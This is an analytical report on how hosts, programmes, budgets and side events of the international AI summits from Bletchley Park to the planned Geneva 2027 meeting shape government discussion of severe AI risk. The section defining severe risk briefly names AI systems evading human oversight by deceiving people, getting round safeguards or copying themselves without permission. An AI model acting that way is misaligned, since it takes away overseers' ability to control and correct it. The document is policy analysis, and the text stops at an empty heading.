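# How agendas and side events at international AI summits shape what governments discuss about AI risk

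## The AI summits and the events around them

The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers discuss artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since then, and Switzerland will host in June 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028. The first summit was mostly about the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Later hosts changed the summit's name and made those dangers one subject among several. People who work on those dangers increasingly met at their own events, held near the summit on the same days.

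According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, ChatGPT's release in late 2022 increased fears in Britain that the government's light-touch approach to AI might not be enough, and the government responded with an AI Safety Institute and an international summit. In its introduction to the meeting, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government argued that AI was advancing so fast that an international conversation about its gravest risks was urgent, and that bias, misinformation and mass automation belonged in existing forums.

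In 2018, before ChatGPT existed, a House of Lords committee suggested holding an AI summit in London by the end of 2019, but the proposed subject was the ethical use of AI.

The table lists the four summits so far and the two that future hosts have announced. Together they make up the summit sequence.

| Date | Place | Official name | Rough attendance | Closing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, UK | AI Safety Summit | 100 to 150 | Bletchley Declaration |
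| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul and online (South Korea and the UK as co-hosts) | AI Seoul Summit | Lower than Bletchley | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | Over 1,000 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet |
| February 2026, from the 16th | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | 250,000 or 600,000 (disputed) | New Delhi Declaration |
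| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | – | – |
| 2028 (planned) | United Arab Emirates | – | – | – |

The attendance figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. The UK government planned for around 100 people at Bletchley. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) later put attendance at approximately 150 representatives over the two days, and South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT counted 140 at the ministerial meeting. For Seoul, where the leaders met by video link, the best guide is *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, which reports that attendance was lower than the year before.

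Attendance at the New Delhi summit is much harder to establish. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), a Brookings Institution article, gives a figure of 600,000 "recorded participants" without explaining who recorded them or how. A figure of 250,000 also circulates, and its basis is no clearer. Either number could be a count of registrations, entries over several days or individual people, and these counts would differ greatly. New Delhi was also the first summit open to people without an invitation, as Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, pointed out there. Comparing 600,000 with Bletchley's 150 is therefore of little use in judging how many people had access to a minister.

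### A series without an institution

The AI summits have no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or fixed membership, and the first hosts volunteered without an agreed selection procedure. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) called the selection of hosts ad hoc and contrasted it with the G7, a group of large advanced economies whose members know the hosting order in advance.

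Each host therefore starts almost afresh, and Switzerland has had to make its own plans for the 2027 summit. The Swiss government has picked a motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate. It expects to spend around CHF6 million, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. It has also chosen to hold the summit back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual event of the UN's telecommunications agency, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026).

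Even the interval between summits is irregular. According to CSIS, participants at Bletchley expected to meet every six months. The Seoul summit came six months later, but Paris came nearly nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi twelve months after Paris. Geneva will follow sixteen months after New Delhi.

The list of participating governments also changes between summits. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government in 2023, lists 28 countries and the European Union. Six months later, 27 countries and the EU backed the ministers' statement at Seoul, according to the texts the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Brazil, China and Ireland dropped out, while Mexico and New Zealand joined. New Zealand later joined the Bletchley declaration too, in October 2024.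 Only ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul leaders' declaration. China did not sign it, and CSIS notes that the hosts had invited China only to the ministerial meeting, as at Bletchley.

Velasco and colleagues see both benefits and drawbacks in this looseness. A host that can shape the event around its own interests has a reason to put its head of government's prestige behind it, and they credit much of the early success to this backing. The drawback, in their view, is that format and results vary from one summit to the next. The first hosts also had expertise in the safety of advanced AI that later ones might lack. They proposed, among other things, a "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts to keep the agenda continuous.

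The summits have some continuity even without such a body. The Bletchley and Seoul texts both refer to the next meeting. In New Delhi, the Swiss president announced the Geneva summit and said Switzerland looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host after it, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). NDTV reported that Switzerland has since named "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue as one of its aims. This suggests that the Swiss government considers the present arrangements unsettled.

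### Three kinds of event

A summit involves dozens of meetings, which differ in who controls them. The main programme consists of the sessions that the host government schedules, including those for leaders and ministers, such as the digital ministers' meeting in Seoul on 22 May 2024. Hosts often divide the programme, or the preparation for it, into subject areas called workstreams. Before the Paris summit, French officials told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics.

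An official side event is one that another organisation runs with the host's accreditation or as part of the host's programme. In October 2023 the UK government partnered with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK on four "official pre-Summit events". The Royal Society used its event to look for AI safety risks across the scientific disciplines. The government promised that the outcomes would feed directly into its planning for the Bletchley summit, so scientists who could not get one of the summit's hundred or so places still had a way to reach the people writing the programme.

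Independent side events are timed around the summit, but someone other than the host organises them, pays for them and chooses the speakers. In Britain, these events are called "the fringe". One example is AI Safety Connect, which Alanoca and Okolo name among the gatherings outside the official programme. They see these gatherings becoming more formal spaces for people who work on AI ethics and safety, especially those the main agenda leaves out.

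Some events are hard to classify. South Korea's foreign ministry ran a separate conference, the AI Global Forum, on the same day and at the same location as the ministers' meeting, with mostly the same participants. This report counts it as part of the main programme because a ministry of the host government organised it, even though it looked like a side event. Location and timing don't determine the category, since an independent event may take place across the road from the ministers and an official one weeks before they arrive.

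### Frontier AI, severe risk and AI safety institutes

For Bletchley, the UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model that met this definition in 2023 may therefore not meet it now. The Bletchley Declaration also covers some narrow systems, which are built for one kind of task, if their capabilities could cause as much harm. Velasco and colleagues use the term "advanced AI" and also include specialised systems.

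Severe risk means large-scale harm from frontier AI. Ministers in Seoul made the term more specific by naming two capabilities that could pose such risks. One is the ability to meaningfully help non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. The other is a system's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission. Before Bletchley, the UK government had divided its concerns in much the same way, into misuse and loss of control, and it counted AI-aided cyberattacks as misuse.

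"AI safety" is a much wider term. The UK government noted that it had no universally agreed definition and used it to mean preventing harms from AI in general, whether physical, psychological or economic, and at any scale from one person to the whole world. A summit session with "safety" in its title may therefore have nothing to do with severe risk.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI systems and studies their risks. The UK and the United States both announced institutes around the time of Bletchley. By the end of the Seoul summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had said they would set up their own. Ten countries and the EU had also signed a statement of intent to make the institutes work together as a network. Some institutes have since changed their names, including the British one, which is now the AI Security Institute.

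A declaration is the closing text that governments endorse at a summit, and none from this series of summits is legally binding. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that companies or states can break without legal penalty.

### From hearing about a risk to acting on it

When people say that a summit or side event "influenced" governments, they can mean anything from a well-attended session to a new law. Influence can be divided into four steps: hearing about a risk, discussing it, putting it in a text, and acting on it.

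Hearing means that an official or minister who could do something about a risk has received information about it. An attendance list or a briefing is evidence of this, but not of what the listener made of the information. Governments discuss a risk when they take it up themselves in a session or negotiation where they can disagree. The risk enters a text only if enough of them accept the wording. Governments act when they put money or effort into addressing the risk, for example by setting up a body, testing a system or passing a rule.

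The chair's summary of Bletchley contains examples of all four. Participants did little more than mention the military use of AI, which the summary records as a risk they noted although it was not the main subject on either day. They also discussed whether developers should, in certain circumstances, have to prove a model safe before releasing it. The summary includes that idea in a list of eight points for future summits, along with giving existing voluntary commitments legal force and having governments test models early in training. The Bletchley Declaration contains no requirement to prove safety, but it does include misuse and problems of human control, in a passage that refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

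The UK government acted on testing by creating an institute to do it. The companies at Bletchley also agreed to support independent testing of their next models, but that was still a promise and should be grouped with the texts until someone runs a test.

The steps need not come in this order, and one need not cause the next. Ritchie and colleagues describe the UK's institute and the Bletchley summit as two responses to the same alarm over ChatGPT, so their account doesn't support crediting the summit with the institute. Governments can also agree on a text before doing the work it calls for. In Seoul, ministers planned to define which capabilities of frontier AI could pose severe risks, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Their statement is good evidence that they accepted the wording, but we would need later records to find out whether anyone did the work.

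The influence of independent side events is even harder to show. An organiser can usually show that officials attended, which is evidence that they heard what was said. To show that the event influenced governments, the organiser would also need some trace of it in what they later discussed, wrote or did, and some reason to think the officials had not picked up the same point elsewhere.

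## How the host country sets the agenda

Ministers at a summit mostly discuss what the host has scheduled, so the choice of host is the first decision about the agenda. Hosts rarely explain how they were chosen or what they wanted from the role. Switzerland is an exception, because internal papers from two of its ministries became public under the country's freedom of information law. In *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), the ministry for the environment, transport, energy and communications (UVEK) and the foreign ministry (EDA) ask the cabinet to back a summit in Geneva in 2027. In the papers, which date from 2025, the ministries write frankly about money and motives. Their account of earlier summits calls for more caution, because Switzerland wanted to host one itself.

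### Choosing the host

According to UVEK and EDA, there is no formal procedure for choosing the next host. By custom, the previous, current and next hosts stay in touch as an informal troika, and the current host has a say in who comes next. The ministries concluded that the decision on the 2027 host belonged to India.

Switzerland campaigned for more than two years to host an AI summit. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge of UVEK, told other governments at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and again in Paris, that Switzerland was interested. Swiss officials had been in close contact with the Indian organisers since December 2024, two months before Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, announced in Paris that India would host the next summit. In June 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, made its plan public in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in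 2027* (2025). The headline implied that the matter was settled, but the text stated only an intention to host.

That autumn the foreign ministry approached India at several levels. Switzerland helped chair the Indian working groups and planned a joint event with India at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The draft budget set aside CHF 130,000 for the bid, including CHF 50,000 for an exhibition stand in New Delhi. Other countries also wanted the 2027 summit, and Swiss diplomats held talks with governments that supported their bid.

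India had still given no official answer at the end of 2025. In late January, the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) confirmed that Switzerland was willing to host and said the final decision would be made at the New Delhi summit. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, met Modi there on 19 February and secured Geneva as the venue. He announced it the same day in a session that Modi and the Brazilian president attended, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

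Parmelin also mentioned the United Arab Emirates as the host for 2028. Governments left New Delhi knowing the next two hosts, although the custom the Swiss ministries described covers only the next one. Naming both may have settled a contest between bidders, but this is a guess, since the ministries did not name Switzerland's rivals.

The agenda played little visible part in the selection. UVEK and EDA had put off planning the 2027 summit's topics until after the New Delhi summit, partly to take its results into account, so India handed over to a government that had not yet chosen what to discuss. Another government that wanted severe risk on the 2027 programme had no obvious stage in the selection when it could ask for this.

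### What the hosts wanted

The Swiss ministries described Bletchley as an attempt by Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, to draw attention to the speed of AI development and the safety risks it brought. This fits the UK government's introduction to the meeting. The government was also setting up its AI Safety Institute, and a summit on frontier AI gave the new body an international audience from the start.

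South Korea, with the UK as co-host, kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusivity. The full title of the leaders' declaration includes the phrase "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI.

France changed the emphasis much more. According to UVEK and EDA, the Paris summit focused on the steps needed to use AI in the public interest and on presenting France as a centre of technology. They said the United States, the EU, India, Canada and France competed there to promise the most investment, with pledges in the hundreds of billions. A summit where countries announce investments gives ministers a reason to talk about growth, and France had an interest in showing that Europe could compete.

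India put development first and presented its summit as one for the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These countries had reason to complain about the earlier summits. The Swiss ministries noted that industrialised states had dominated the first three and that, apart from India, few representatives of the Global South had come to Paris.

In June 2025, UVEK and EDA presented the cabinet with five aims of Switzerland's own. They wanted to show off Swiss AI research and business, act as a bridge between rival powers, strengthen Geneva as a seat of international organisations, promote AI that respects international law, and get more Swiss companies to use the technology. Their reasons for strengthening Geneva were the most specific. The ministries feared that digital policy would move to the UN's headquarters in New York, that cities in the Gulf and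 elsewhere in Europe would lure organisations away, and that American policy was shrinking the international bodies that remained.

None of the five covers severe risk. The ministries wrote that the world would need rules to control AI's risks, but their examples of harm were discriminatory results, opaque decisions and the misuse of sensitive data. They did not mention AI-aided weapons or loss of human control. As things stood, a Swiss summit would have covered severe risk only if someone added it later.

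The hosts also put different kinds of people in charge. Sunak gave the preparations for Bletchley to two personal representatives, the technology investor Matt Clifford and the former diplomat Jonathan Black. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, appointed a special envoy, Anne Bouverot, who had once run the mobile phone industry's trade body. India left the work to its ministry of electronics and information technology. An envoy can speak for a president or prime minister, which helps when persuading other governments. But the job usually ends soon after the summit, and the host government may then lose the envoy's contacts.

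### From "safety" to "action" to "impact"

The word "safety" disappeared from the summit's title after the first meeting. The second was called the AI Seoul Summit, and it was followed by the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The last two names suited their hosts, since the French government wanted measures and investments to announce and the Indian government wanted people to judge AI by what it did for development.

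Most of the evidence suggests that the summits' new names did not cause the shift away from severe risk. The first summit's title was broader than its agenda, because the UK government defined AI safety to include harms of every kind and size but focused the summit on the gravest. The Seoul summit dropped "safety" from its title, yet the ministers there were more specific about severe risk than the Bletchley Declaration had been. For Paris and New Delhi, it is harder to tell whether the title or the programme came first, because in each case one government chose both.

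Geneva is a better test because its papers have dates. In June 2025 two Swiss ministries, UVEK and EDA, argued that hosting would show Switzerland's commitment to digital governance that promotes both trust and innovation. Nearly fourteen months later the cabinet chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". In the meantime other organisations made up their own names for the summit. *AI Action Plan for Switzerland* (2025), from the business association digitalswitzerland, refers to the "Global AI Action Summit Geneva 2027". The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, wrote "Swiss AI Action Summit" on a chart in *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026). The official name, Geneva AI Summit 2027, doesn't indicate a theme. The summit's priorities are close to those the ministries had before anyone had chosen a name or motto.

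Once the host has chosen its words, anyone who wants something from the summit can use them to argue for it. In *Parldigi direkt*, Gerhard Andrey (2026), a Green member of the Swiss parliament, argues under the heading of innovation through trust that extreme risks should be at the centre of the Geneva summit. He warns against a meeting that ends with nothing more than a nice group photo.

### Preparing Geneva 2027

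BAKOM, the communications office within UVEK, leads the project with support from the foreign ministry. The economics ministry has since joined them, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The cabinet did not name the defence ministry among the departments, though other federal agencies also take part.

Consultation began on 20 October 2025, when the two lead ministries briefed federal offices and outside groups. The offices and groups had until the end of November to suggest themes, and together they submitted more than 80. The outside groups took part through the Plateforme Tripartite, a forum that BAKOM runs and anyone may join.

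A second round followed in spring 2026. At the government's invitation, the foundation ICT4Peace held a workshop during a conference in Zurich. Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reports that about 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society attended, and that two of the officials preparing the summit, Thomas Schneider of BAKOM and Markus Reubi of the foreign ministry, moderated. ICT4Peace (2026) asked participants, among other things, how Switzerland could organise pre-events, side events and "many diverse work-streams" so that they fitted together. An online call brought in another 55 submissions, 52 of them with substantive answers, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*.

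The organisers gave their report to the Plateforme Tripartite on 13 April. In ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), they say the report is not a representative survey. They ran the workshop and the online call under the Chatham House rule, which lets people share what was said but not who said it, so readers can't tell whether a suggestion came from a ministry, a company or a campaigner.

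In August 2026 the cabinet announced two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Neither consultation's influence is easy to see in them. Both priorities could have come from the ministries' June 2025 paper, and they are so broad that most suggestions would fit under one or the other. Sessions on dangerous capabilities and on chatbots in schools, for example, would both fit under the second.

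The consultations may have more influence on the detailed programme, which is still undecided. BAKOM wants the framework to leave room for developments in a fast-moving field (*Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). UVEK and EDA had likewise told the cabinet that themes they chose in 2025 would very probably be out of date within months. They planned to start work on the programme in September 2026, with working groups that would prepare declarations or agreements before the ministers arrived.

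On the day it announced the priorities, the cabinet appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of CERN, as its delegate. Her task is to coordinate the preparations, bring in senior people from Switzerland and abroad, and encourage initiatives that could become summit results. She can influence what happens under the two priorities, but she is carrying out objectives the cabinet has already set.

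Switzerland mainly wants ministers rather than heads of government to come to Geneva. Rösti has said publicly that this allows "concrete" discussions, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). Inside government, the reasons were mostly financial. UVEK and EDA told the cabinet that heads of government would add several million francs for security, protocol and hospitality, while Geneva could handle ministers without special arrangements. They admitted that Bletchley and Paris had drawn far more attention than Seoul, but expected Switzerland to lose less by inviting ministers than a country with a powerful president would.

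Holding a summit for ministers instead of heads of government limits its agenda. Velasco and colleagues credited much of the early summits' success to the prestige that heads of government lent them. A minister for digital affairs may know the subject better than a president, but will often have to consult their government before agreeing to anything new, particularly on weapons or national security.

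Cost also explains the link with AI for Good, the ITU's annual event. UVEK and EDA wanted to hold the summit directly before or after it, because many of the right people would already be in Geneva and the ITU's event could supply the surrounding programme. At the time, they expected AI for Good to run from 21 to 25 June 2027. The summit is now set for 21 and 22 June, so the two will overlap unless the ITU moves its event by a few days. The AI for Good audience will have broad interests. The event's themes in 2026 included health, farming, mobility, education and robotics.

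Other organisations can join the preparations through a series of pre-events called "Road to Geneva". One was a conference near Lausanne on 10 November 2026 about how Switzerland should deal with its dependence on American and Chinese AI. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), published by C4DT, a centre for digital trust at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, describes the conference as officially approved. Approval makes such a conference an official side event, but it doesn't commit the ministers to discussing the participants' recommendations.

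### Who pays

The Geneva summit is cheap compared with others in the series. UVEK and EDA put the cost of Bletchley at about CHF 43 million and the cost of Paris, excluding security, at €13 million. Six months later they put the Paris cost at about CHF 11 million. They did not say whether the British figure included security, so the comparison is rough.

For Geneva they drew up this draft budget in December 2025:

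| Item | CHF |
|---|---|
| Venue, event agency, logistics and security | 2,900,000 |
| High-level sessions, including catering | 600,000 |
| Communications and branding | 575,000 |
| Exhibition space and evening reception | 455,000 |
| Preparation, including the bid to India | 355,000 |
| Reserve of 10 per cent | 488,500 |
| Total | 5,373,500 |

The budget's preparation line includes CHF 85,000 for meetings of about five working groups, which are supposed to produce the agreements. Two lunches and three coffee breaks for about 2,200 people cost CHF 375,000, more than four times as much. The budget doesn't include officials' salaries, so it leaves out most of the work on the content. Even so, each working group meets only once in Geneva and otherwise talks online, which gives governments little time to settle disagreements.

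The estimate has since risen to around CHF 6 million. The cabinet had ruled out new federal money from the start, so UVEK offered CHF 2 million from its existing budget and the foreign ministry about CHF 1.4 million in staff and services. The remaining CHF 2 million had to come from outside funders or other parts of the administration, or the summit would not take place in Switzerland. By December 2025 cantons, companies, foundations, civil society groups and universities had promised CHF 2.5 million, nearly half the draft budget, though CHF 750,000 of this was still only a verbal promise. The ministries looked for Swiss donors first and required every donor to have a real connection with the country.

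The same papers list what sponsors get for their money. A "gold" partner pays at least CHF 250,000 and receives a panel seat in a session of the official programme, six places at the core summit and two at a dinner for senior executives. A "silver" partner pays at least CHF 75,000 and may run its own event in the surrounding programme. Entry to the core summit is by invitation only and no tickets are sold, but the smallest package, at CHF 5,000, includes one place.

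In August 2026 the cabinet promised that sponsors' money would not influence the summit's "strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes". Read strictly, the promise allows the gold package, because a sponsor can sit on a panel without having chosen its topic. The government may also have changed the terms since 2025. But if the package still includes panel seats, companies can pay for a chance to speak to ministers in the official programme, which a research group on severe risk with a small budget can't afford.

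Businesses can also contribute to the summit without buying a sponsorship package. Encouraged by Rösti, digitalswitzerland drew up its AI action plan with BAKOM and the consultancy Accenture as a contribution to the summit. The organization is now an official partner and is planning a large side event, according to its announcement, *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*.

### Swiss politics and the Geneva agenda

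A host country's domestic politics can change the summit's agenda. In September 2026 Rösti told a business audience in Bern that Switzerland's main aim was to make itself attractive to AI companies, and that progress in international cooperation came second. He supports only minimal regulation and wants companies to set many of the standards themselves, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). He saw recent decisions by large American AI companies to slow down as a sign that they were managing some of the risk on their own.

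Members of every parliamentary group in the National Council, the larger chamber, objected in early October. According to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*, they wanted the summit to focus on extreme risks and produce results that others could verify, and thought being a good host was not enough. Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party, one of the members, pointed to automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, described this as growing political pressure on the minister.

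The Swiss parliament has several motions on the subject before it. If both chambers pass it, a motion from Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories would instruct the government to use the Geneva summit to start work on a legally binding international agreement on the severe risks of especially capable AI. The cabinet opposed the motion in November, though it shares part of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

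Six days later the cabinet was ready to accept a different set of motions. These would have Switzerland work towards internationally coordinated minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, and support a network for shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification. The National Council has to vote on them next. The cabinet gave no reasons, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. It most likely answered differently this time because standards require less of governments than a treaty does. The accepted motions would also oblige Switzerland only to try, and other countries could still refuse.

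Even so, this is a considerable change from the five aims of June 2025. The pressure came from Swiss members of parliament, who would have had little influence over the agenda if India had chosen another bidder instead of Geneva. In that case another country's parliament, or none, would have had that influence. Priorities can also be lost when the host changes. Sunak was out of office eight months after Bletchley, and the countries that had agreed with his priorities had no way of keeping them on the next host's programme.

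### What passes to the next host

Rösti wants the Geneva summit to end in a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later, in the United Arab Emirates. He has also said that Switzerland doesn't want to negotiate anything half-finished. These aims are hard to combine, because a declaration that needs another year of work depends on the next host being willing to continue it, and the Emirates has no obligation to do so.

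At the Seoul summit, ministers planned to define dangerous capabilities in time for the Paris summit, but France then gave that summit a different emphasis. The series has no permanent staff, so nobody outside the participating governments was responsible for following up on the work. The Geneva summit's budget covers translation, banners and a VIP lounge but includes nothing for checking whether earlier promises were kept. A working group could do this if the Swiss government asked it to.

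Expertise passes between hosts somewhat better because countries bid to host. Switzerland helped to chair Indian working groups, citing continuity as one reason, and plans to invite representatives of all previous hosts to Geneva. But much of this contact happened while Switzerland was waiting for India's decision, which was a poor time to criticise the Indian programme or press for more on severe risk. Swiss officials also learned how India prepared a broad summit. Britain's experience with a narrow one dated from three summits earlier, and Rösti had attended that summit only as a guest.

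## Where safety sits in the official programme and who hears it

After a host has chosen its priorities, officials turn them into a programme with rooms, times and guest lists. Two summits can both have safety on the agenda, but a prime minister may discuss it in private with the companies that build AI systems at one, while researchers discuss it at the other on a public panel that most ministers don't attend.

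### From eight roundtables to seven working groups

The UK government released the one-page Bletchley programme about two weeks before the summit. Delegates would spend most of the first day in two rounds of four roundtables. The first round would cover the risks of frontier AI, and the second would cover what companies, governments and scientists should do. The day would end with a panel on AI in education.

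The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' conclusions from the three first-round roundtables on severe risk. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, chaired the roundtable on misuse, where participants concluded that GPT-4 and similar models made it slightly easier for less skilled people to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the one on unpredictable advances, where participants were particularly concerned about open models because a developer can't withdraw a dangerous one after releasing it.

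Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. The participants thought existing models posed no existential risk but had too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. They also considered restricting or even pausing some frontier development while work on safety continued.

Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the fourth roundtable, on AI's integration into society, which covered elections, crime, online safety and inequality. Her summary calls the risks already known "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Some delegates evidently thought the gravest dangers lay outside the three sessions on severe risk, even at the summit with the narrowest agenda.

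On the second day Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts to discuss how to address the risks. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met the other ministers at the same time. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, chaired a roundtable that day on priorities up to 2028, and the UK government published a summary of it.

In Seoul, leaders and ministers met on separate days. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired the leaders' session by video link, and selected companies used it to present the safety measures they had taken since Bletchley, according to CSIS. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that adding innovation and inclusivity to the agenda diluted what had made Bletchley unusual, but safety was still a subject for leaders as well as ministers.

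France divided the Paris summit's work into five workstreams, one of which covered trust, safety and security. The summit also brought in subjects such as the public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure, according to Bhatt's *From Safety to Impact* (2026). A workstream does not guarantee that leaders will spend time on its subject. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, concludes in its preview of the New Delhi summit, *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026), that the Paris summit largely ignored the risks and played them down. JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned that excessive regulation could hobble the industry, according to Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins*.

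India planned on a much larger scale. The organisers had three guiding principles, which they called "sutras" (people, planet and progress), and seven working groups, the "chakras". PMO India, the prime minister's office, listed the groups' subjects:

- economic growth and social good
- democratising AI resources
- inclusion for social empowerment
- safe and trusted AI
- human capital
- science
- resilience, innovation and efficiency

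India chaired each group alongside other countries and consulted more than 500 organisations, according to the Carnegie Endowment. NDTV reported that the groups included over 100 countries.

Brazil and Japan co-chaired the group on Safe and Trusted AI. Transformer reported that the group planned two products. The first was a "trusted AI commons", a collection of tools for tasks such as evaluating AI systems and reducing bias. The second was a global governance framework, but the organisers had released few details about it a week before the summit. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, told Transformer that the safety and security of frontier models were still "on the table". But he thought the conversation had moved on from Bletchley, and that in two years the worst had not come true.

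The four programmes compare as follows:

| Summit | Main parts of the programme | Place of severe risk | Who could attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | Eight roundtables and a panel; then a leaders' group and a ministers' meeting | Three roundtables, and part of the leaders' discussion | Invited delegates only |
| Seoul | Online leaders' session; ministers' meeting; AI Global Forum | Companies reported to leaders on safety; ministers discussed dangerous capabilities | Invited governments and companies, with China at the ministers' meeting only |
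| Paris | Five workstreams | Part of one workstream | Over 1,000 people, with restricted access to the main summit |
| New Delhi | Seven working groups; hundreds of public sessions | Part of one working group, and at least one panel | The general public, but not on every day |

### Counting the sessions on severe risk

The Bletchley programme has few enough sessions to count by hand. Under a strict rule, a session is about severe risk if the host describes its main subject as large-scale harm from frontier AI. Every session has equal weight, regardless of length, and opening and closing speeches don't count.

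The first day's nine sessions were eight roundtables and the education panel. Three of the nine, or 33 per cent, meet the rule because they covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. A looser rule that also included sessions on managing the risks of frontier AI would add all four roundtables in the second round and raise the share to seven of nine, or 78 per cent. Neither rule includes Schaake's roundtable or the education panel.

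Including the second day changes the shares only a little. Sunak's group and the ministers' meeting bring the total to eleven sessions, and the strict share falls to 27 per cent. The looser share becomes 73 per cent if it includes Sunak's discussion of how to address the risks but not the ministers' talks on next steps.

These percentages describe the whole programme, but delegates could join only one roundtable per round, so each heard only part of it. If the four groups in the first round were equal in size, three quarters of the delegates discussed severe risk directly and the rest discussed elections, crime and inequality.

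New Delhi can't be counted in the same way because the day-by-day outline in IndiaAI's *Agenda*, published by the government's AI programme, has no session titles. *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) gives the best figure for the size of the summit's programme. It analysed 793 public events but did not count those on severe risk. NDTV's *Agenda To Schedule* (2026) similarly mentions more than 700 planned sessions.

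Based on Gupta's total, New Delhi would have needed about 264 sessions on severe risk to match Bletchley's strict share. Nothing indicates that the organisers divided the events equally among the seven working groups, but if they had, Safe and Trusted AI would have had about 113, or 14 per cent. The share for severe risk would have been lower, because some of those sessions would have been about bias or consumer trust. One panel on 20 February certainly covered severe risk, and a single session is 0.1 per cent of the total.

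A range from 0.1 to 14 per cent is too wide to serve as an estimate, and even the upper end depends on a guess. A proper count would need the full list of titles and descriptions, and ideally two people classifying them separately. It would also need to report both the number of sessions and their share of the programme. If New Delhi had held only four sessions on severe risk, it would still have had more than Bletchley's first day, but they would have made up just 0.5 per cent of its programme.

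### Who organised the New Delhi sessions

Apar Gupta, founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, published the results of the mapping on 15 February 2026, the day before the summit opened. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, attributes the analysis to the foundation and says it covered side events as well as the official programme.

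The first part of the mapping classified the 793 events by organiser. Central and state government bodies helped to organise about 40 per cent of them (roughly 317), and multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35 per cent (roughly 278). If the two groups don't overlap, everyone else organised about 200. Gupta concluded that the government and large technology companies controlled the agenda.

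The second part was what Gupta called a "rough keyword analysis". Words such as "innovation", "growth" and "infrastructure" appeared throughout the agenda. "Human rights", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries.

The count of organisers is more useful than the comparison of keywords. Gupta's article does not explain how the foundation classified events with several organisers, but a gap between 75 per cent and 25 per cent would remain even if a fair number were misclassified. For the keywords, Gupta searched the whole agenda for the economic terms but reported the absence of the rights terms only from plenary titles. A few titles are also a poor guide to what people discuss in a session.

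The mapping is only indirect evidence about severe risk. Neither of Gupta's lists contains "safety", "security" or "loss of control", and a ministry or company can organise a session on dangerous capabilities as easily as a campaign group can. The mapping does show who decided what most of the sessions were about. Researchers on severe risk who wanted a place in the programme had to compete for a small part of it or persuade a government body or company to include them.

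### The day, the room and the audience

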